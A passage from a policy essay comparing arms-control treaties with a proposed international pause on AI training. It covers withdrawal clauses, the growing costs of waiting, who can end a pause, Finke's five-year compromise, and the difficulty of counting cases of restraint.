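| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years at least | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first, now indefinite | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea, though many states don't recognise its exit |
| ABM Treaty | Indefinite | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | United States |
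| Biological Weapons Convention | Indefinite | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| START, on nuclear arsenals | 15 years, with extensions | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement | Indefinite | One year's notice, after the first three years | United States, twice |

(Finke gives the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X says three.)

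Some of the surveyed treaties expire on a set date, and most let a dissatisfied member leave, but none specifies what evidence would show that the danger had passed and the restrictions could end. This seldom matters for weapons, because a country that isn't building battleships saves money every year and has no reason to want the restrictions lifted.

With AI, the costs of waiting accumulate. If the $50 billion annual cost in the earlier example grew by 20 per cent a year, because better models would otherwise have spread to more industries, the total would reach about $370 billion after five years and $1.3 trillion after ten. A finance minister might therefore accept a five-year pause but refuse one with no stated end, even if everyone says it will probably last five years.

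A government considering a pause also has to ask who can end it. Suppose each member has a 50 per cent chance every year of judging that development has become safe, independently of the others. If all members must agree to end the pause, it lasts four years on average with two members and 32 years with five. If any one member can end it, the average is about 16 months with two members and little more than a year with five. Governments that want the benefits of AI worry about requiring unanimity, while those that fear its dangers worry about letting a single member end the pause.

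Finke proposes a compromise: a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit on training compute. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. This protects a government from an indefinite loss, but Finke acknowledges that developers who expect a deadline to hold can spend the time preparing to race as soon as it passes, for example by buying chips.

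He would also let a member leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. His main worry is that a country outside the agreement could suddenly get enough chips to catch up, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took roughly four months to build. He wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

In practice, a powerful state can leave most treaties whenever it wants. President George W. Bush justified leaving the ABM Treaty by pointing to terrorists and "rogue" states, and nobody had the power to overrule him. The ability to leave weakens the American objection that a pause might become permanent. Leaving would restore the right to train larger models, but it wouldn't bring back researchers who had changed careers or customers who had moved to a supplier outside the agreement. Easy exit also makes it harder for each side to rely on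 the other to stay.

### The cases nobody counts

These examples may give a misleading picture of how often restraint works, because historians study the attempts that left treaties or transcripts. Suppose governments consider restraining 40 technologies, hold talks on 20 and reach lasting agreements on 10. Someone who looks only at the talks will find a success rate of 50 per cent, but agreements cover only 25 per cent of the technologies. If, without holding talks, governments also chose not to pursue another 10, the overall rate of restraint is 50 per cent.

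Restraint without a treaty is hard to identify. CNAS counts anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs (nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation) as cases where the superpowers held back without a formal agreement. But someone studying treaties would count the failed negotiations over anti-satellite weapons as a failure, and both countries had tested such weapons. The United States also built neutron warheads in the 1980s, though it didn't deploy them in Europe. Governments drop some projects because they cost too much or don't work, and may later describe the decision as restraint.

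Which treaties count as successes also depends on when they are judged. In 1985, the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked fairly successful to many people, apart from one suspicious outbreak of anthrax. Nobody can be sure that every treaty now listed as a success is one.

Cases of restraint are probably harder to count in research than in weapons. A scientist who drops an experiment because it looks dangerous, or a ministry that declines to fund one, may never record the reason. AI developers could already have abandoned some lines of work because they looked dangerous, and competitors would have no way of knowing.
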